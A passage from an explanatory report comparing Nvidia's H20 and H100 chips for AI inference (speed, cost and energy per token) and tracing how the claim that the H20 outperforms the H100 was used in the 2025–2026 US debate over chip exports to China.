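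Better software can recover some of the loss. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rearranges MLA's calculations so that the long context, rather than a chip's 16 attention heads, fills the 64-row blocks that Hopper processors work in. It tests the attention step alone on an H20, in 16-bit, at batch sizes of 16 and 32. At batch size 16 and 64K tokens of context, speed rose from 32 to 89 trillion operations per second, or from 22% to 60% of the chip's peak. This supports the explanation that partly empty blocks waste much of the H20's limited computing power.

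The gain for a whole model is smaller. Dege and colleagues estimate that attention takes about 30% of a decoding step at batch size 16 and 16K tokens. Their software ran attention about 2.3 times as fast at that setting, which would shorten the step by 17%. Their test shows that the H20 is more usable than it appeared with earlier software, but they had no H100 to compare it with, so the test doesn't show which chip is faster.

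### Tokens per dollar and per watt

A slower chip can still be the better buy. Chen and colleagues used a cloud price of $11.06 an hour for an H100 and estimated $4.63 for an H20 from the relative cost of complete systems. Applying those 2024 prices to the idealised 70-billion-parameter example, which counts only the weights, gives these costs per million output tokens:

| Batch size | H20 | H100 |
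|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22.50 | $64.20 |
| 295 | $0.61 | $0.22 |

The H20 produces nearly three times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at the small batch, while the H100 produces nearly three times as many as the H20 at the large one. The H100 is faster above 44 requests but cheaper per token only above about 105. An operator with batches between those sizes would get more tokens per second from an H100 and more tokens per dollar from H20s.

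These dollar amounts are out of date. The InferenceX figure of $0.18 per million tokens for the H100 at the lower user speed implies a cost of only about $1.20 an hour, although it may cover different expenses. The ratio between the two chips' prices matters more and varies less between sources. It is 2.4 in the Lamina paper and 2.5 in StepFun's assumed rental prices for the H20 and H800. In Zhu and colleagues' relative purchase prices, the H800 costs 2.85 times as much as the H20.

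At any of those ratios, DeepSeek's H800s and Ant's H20s are within about 10% of each other in decoded tokens per dollar. If the H100 costs as much as the H800, the H100s in the LMSYS result deliver 37% to 64% more tokens per dollar than the H20s. So the production evidence doesn't settle which chip is cheaper for DeepSeek's models, but it explains why a company that can get H20s would use them.

Zhu and colleagues also tested H20s paired with L40S chips. They ran three mixture-of-experts models of 132 to 317 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, with a median prompt of 571 tokens, a median answer of 159 tokens and a limit of 150 milliseconds per token. For the same purchase cost, the mixed cluster decoded up to 1.86 times as many tokens as H20s alone running Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software. The standard programs did better on H20s than on L40S chips, but the test again included no H100 or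 H800.

There seem to be no published measurements of the H20's energy use per token. If both chips drew their maximum power, the idealised example would use 7.0 joules per token on the H20 and 14.6 on the H100 at batch size 1. At batch size 295, it would use 0.19 joules on the H20 and 0.05 on the H100. The small-batch figures probably overstate the H20's advantage, since an H100 that is mostly waiting for memory may draw less than its full 700 watts.

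*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the H100 and H200. The H200 consistently used less energy per token on dense models, while the results for mixture-of-experts models varied. The paper also found that answer length can affect energy use more than the choice of chip. On an H200 running a 1-billion-parameter model, with 16 requests of 4K tokens each, lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per output token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the fixed amount of energy used for prefill was spread over more output. Short answers to long prompts would therefore use especially large amounts of energy per output token on the H20, which at full power would use almost four times as much energy as the H100 for the same prefill.

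## How was the claim used in the 2025 fight over selling the H20 to China?

People who argued over H20 sales in 2025 relied far more on the chip's specifications and one sentence from SemiAnalysis than on measurements. The campaign for a ban began without the SemiAnalysis claim. In January and February, lawmakers from both parties asked the Trump administration to restrict the H20 after learning that DeepSeek had used gaps in the export controls to train its models. Senator Elizabeth Warren recalled this in an April letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). On March 7, Somala's *Ban the H20* added the comparison with the H100.

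### From a fast chip to a case for controls

The H20's inference speed matters for export policy only if inference itself matters, and US officials had designed their controls around training. Somala and the Institute for Progress both argue that the distinction between training and inference has become less clear.

A reasoning model tends to give better answers when it writes more intermediate steps, so a company with more inference capacity can get better answers from the same model. The company can also use the best answers as synthetic data to train its next base model. Somala describes this as a loop, because the stronger base model becomes a stronger reasoning model, which then produces better data.

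Reinforcement learning also depends on inference. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, although the whole procedure counts as training. IFP concludes that chips like the H20 now help companies develop frontier models as well as run them, and that limits on computing power do not account for this. It cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that inference made up 40% of Nvidia chip use in early 2024, up from 10% six or seven years earlier.

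Somala also argues for acting early, because export controls take one to two years to have their full effect and chips can still run inference long after they have become too slow for training. Every H20 that reached China would therefore remain useful for years.

This is a good argument for caring about inference, but it doesn't fit well with the 20% figure. No user is waiting for synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts, so a developer can often generate them in large batches, where the H100 is much faster. Somala also concedes that China could keep expanding its inference capacity with older Nvidia chips and Chinese ones, which limits what a ban on the H20 could achieve.

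### The April license requirement

In early April, the news site The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP assumed a price of about $12,000 each and estimated that the orders covered 1.3 million chips, on top of roughly a million already in China. On April 15, IFP published *The H20 Problem*, which called on the Bureau of Industry and Security to stop the shipments.

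IFP put the 20% figure in its summary but based its legal case on existing US rules that forbade companies to send such chips to China for use in a supercomputer. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 200,000 trillion single-precision (32-bit) operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and IFP estimated that they would fit into about 15,000 cubic feet. To stay within the law, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate clusters. The calculation uses only the H20's computing power, where the chip is weak.

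IFP also suspected that Tencent had already built such a cluster to train its Hunyuan-Large model. The evidence was indirect, since Tencent's published instructions for using H20s cover only fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training.

By then the government had already acted. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator dated April 15, disclosed that officials had told the company on April 9 that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. Warren's letter, also from April 15, protested against press reports that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. Warren and IFP were both asking for a restriction the government had already imposed, so IFP's published report can't have prompted the decision. Somala's essay and the lawmakers' earlier letters came early enough to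 have had some influence.

The license requirement covered the H20 and any other circuits "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of the links between chips. Officials thus defined the controlled products by what the H20 does well and left out its computing power. But the reason they gave Nvidia was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia's account of the decision doesn't mention inference or the H100.

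Some news coverage at the time was more careful than IFP about speed. Reuters' *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* described the H20 as "competitive" at inference with some of the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere.

The government imposed the requirement through a letter to the company, which is quick but sets no general threshold. IFP wanted a permanent rule and proposed two versions. One would extend the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 restriction on sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which covered only memory sold separately, to data-center chips that come with such memory attached. The other would add memory bandwidth to the existing limits on total processing performance and performance density, with a threshold that officials could update as technology changed. Either version would cover the H20 whether or not it is faster than the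 H100.

### The July reversal and the open letter

In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it licenses would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to negotiations over Chinese shipments of rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the change on technical grounds and called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

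Critics answered with two different comparisons. In a July 18 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) compared the H20 with Huawei's chips and called it significantly better than anything Chinese companies could make. Ten days later, in an open letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), twenty former officials and policy experts wrote that the H20 "outperforms even the H100" for inference tasks.

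The letter's signers gave no number or conditions for the comparison. Their only source for it was IFP's report, and Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, also signed the letter. The report's only source was the November 2023 SemiAnalysis article, which gave an unexplained estimate for a chip not yet in mass production. Twenty months after that article, Export Compliance Daily repeated the comparison as fact, without attribution, in its article on the letter.

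The signers also argued that AI chips were scarce and that H20s used components and factory capacity that Nvidia could have put into its newer Blackwell chips for American buyers. They expected China's military to use the H20 and the models that ran on it. They feared that giving way once would encourage China to ask for more and make US controls less credible to allies.

### The "obsolete" chip and the 15% deal

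In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia could sell the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. In remarks that ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* reproduces, he said he had asked Huang for 20% and settled on 15%. He called the chip "obsolete" and argued that selling it gave little away, because Huawei had a similar chip, or China could combine two chips to make up any difference. He contrasted it with Blackwell, which the US would not sell to China at full strength.

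On an earnings call later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

On the ChinaTalk podcast, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, responded to Trump. Heim agreed that the H20 is bad at calculating and not an amazing chip for training. But he said its memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s was higher than that of the H100 or any Chinese chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910C at 3.2 TB/s. Memory bandwidth had become more valuable since Nvidia designed the chip because of models that generate long reasoning before answering. Heim also pointed to rumors of a version with faster memory and the same computing power, which the existing thresholds would not have stopped.

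Trump's remark about combining two chips holds up reasonably well on these numbers. Two 910Cs together have 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, far more than one H20. The difficulty is how many chips Huawei could make, which Heim considered the most important point. Lutnick had put Huawei's output at 200,000 a year, while Nvidia was projected to sell a million or more H20s. If all 200,000 were 910Cs, their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of 160,000 H20s. IFP thought Huawei might have enough stockpiled parts for about a million 910Cs, which would make the difference considerably smaller, but doubted that Huawei could replace those parts once they ran out. Heim asked only that the government reduce the number of H20s sold to China.

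### The case for selling

Nvidia argued that the ban had hurt the United States and helped its rivals. The company had taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of the chips. According to The Decoder, Huang called the ban a "failure" that only strengthened competitors such as Huawei. Nvidia dismissed the open letter as "misguided", denied that the H20 would improve anyone's military capabilities, and argued that sales would win over developers around the world.

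The strongest part of this argument is about developers. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips write for its software, CUDA, and switching to another company's chips is slow and costly. Each Chinese company that moves to Huawei gives Huawei revenue and helps it improve its software. Lutnick made a similar case for keeping China "addicted" to American technology.

IFP answered that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so canceled Chinese orders would free production for other customers. That may be true of future production, but Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge shows that the company couldn't simply redirect what it had already made or ordered. Heim's reply to the argument about dependence is more persuasive. Chinese companies were already buying Huawei chips in case US policy changed again, and China had committed to making its own. More H20 sales might slow that effort but were unlikely to end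 it.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* offers a different defense, reconstructing the best reasons the administration could have had for the policy without endorsing it. Leicht argues that since 2022 the US had aimed its controls at China's ability to develop frontier models and had left the wider Chinese economy alone. China's leaders resented this but adapted by pursuing independence in training hardware and building their economic plans around spreading AI through every industry, which requires a lot of inference. A country that can import only H20s still lacks the chips to build a competitive frontier model from scratch.

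On this view, China would take a ban on inference chips as a sign that the US now wanted to hold back China's economic growth. China was already doing what it could to compete commercially, so it might respond by other means. Leicht's examples include sabotage of American AI projects, a state-run AI program, tighter limits on rare earths and accelerated plans against Taiwan. If the US government believed it was winning the AI race, it would have good reason not to provoke any of this. Chinese factories would eventually meet domestic demand anyway, so the extra H20s would matter for only a few years. In the meantime, they would delay Chinese efforts to design chips and models to work closely together.

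Leicht acknowledges the weak points. Each H20 used for inference can free a more powerful chip for training, so the line between inference and training is less clear than the doctrine requires. Each H20 can also free a Huawei chip for export, which would damage the administration's plan to spread American AI technology abroad. The escalation argument also depends on how Chinese leaders would have read a permanent ban, and Leicht can only guess at that. By then they had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20, which suggests that they did not regard it as essential.

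### Which arguments need the 20% figure

The figure matters most to the open letter's argument that it is inconsistent for the government to restrict the H100 because it is so capable, yet allow sales to China of a chip that outperforms it. That argument fails if the H20 isn't faster at inference. Even if it is, the argument is weak, because officials set the limits that cover the H100 mainly with training in mind, and neither IFP nor the letter's signers suggested that the H20 was better at training.

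IFP's ranking of the H20 above Huawei's Ascend 910C also depends on the figure. If the 910C runs at 60% of the H100's speed, the figure makes the H20 twice as fast as the Huawei chip. But in the deployments of DeepSeek's models, the H20 decoded at 26% to 38% of the speed of the H100s and H800s. If the 910C also ran at 60% of the H100's speed on that work, it would be 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast as an H20, and Trump would have been right about the individual chips. The comparison is rough, but it shows that the ranking can reverse depending on the workload.

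Heim's argument about quantity survives almost any assumption. The number of H100s that 1.3 million H20s could replace depends on how one compares them:

| Basis of comparison | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| The 20% figure | about 1.56 million |
| Decoding DeepSeek's models | about 330,000 to 500,000 |
| Computing power alone | just under 200,000 |

The lowest of these is still about the size of Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI that IFP described as the largest in the world at the time. The reported order looks up to eight times as large with the 20% figure as with the least favorable measure, but it would have been a major addition to China's capacity by either one.

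The arguments about chip shortages, military use and supercomputers don't involve the H100's speed. In April, Warren argued for a ban, partly because reasoning models are important, without comparing the two chips. Nvidia's argument about developers doesn't depend on the H20 being slower than the H100. Leicht accepts that the H20 is a "remarkably capable" inference chip, and a more capable chip would, if anything, strengthen Leicht's argument, since banning it would do more damage to China's economic plans.

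### The H200 and the 2026 rules

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200 to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Council on Foreign Relations put the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's. Once the government was willing to license a chip better than both the H20 and the H100, whether the H20 beat the H100 mattered much less for policy. The decision also counts against Leicht's reconstruction as an account of the administration's thinking, because the H200 is a powerful training chip and a doctrine of restricting training chips would have kept it out of China.

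The rule that followed on January 15, 2026 uses memory bandwidth. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review, instead of likely refusal, if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. IFP had proposed nearly the opposite, a bandwidth limit that would bring the H20 under control. The new ceiling is well above the H20's 4,000 GB/s and makes it easier to export chips that were already controlled.

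The H20 meets both technical criteria but probably not the commercial ones. A qualifying chip must be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. If Nvidia sells no H20s in the US, the rule doesn't make it easier to sell them in China. Exporters must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity, which was one of the main concerns raised in the open letter.

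Another rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is required when that access exceeds a combined processing performance of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, or about 5,070 chips with the H20's computing power. Memory bandwidth doesn't count toward the threshold.

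James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported limited H200 deliveries in August, by which time Chinese chips had taken much of the market. In November, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, disclosed that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. Nvidia had since stopped shipping them, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Kress gave no reason and did not indicate whether the halt was permanent. Because the H20 is a Hopper chip, the halt applies to it too, unless the government has lifted the April 2025 license requirement.
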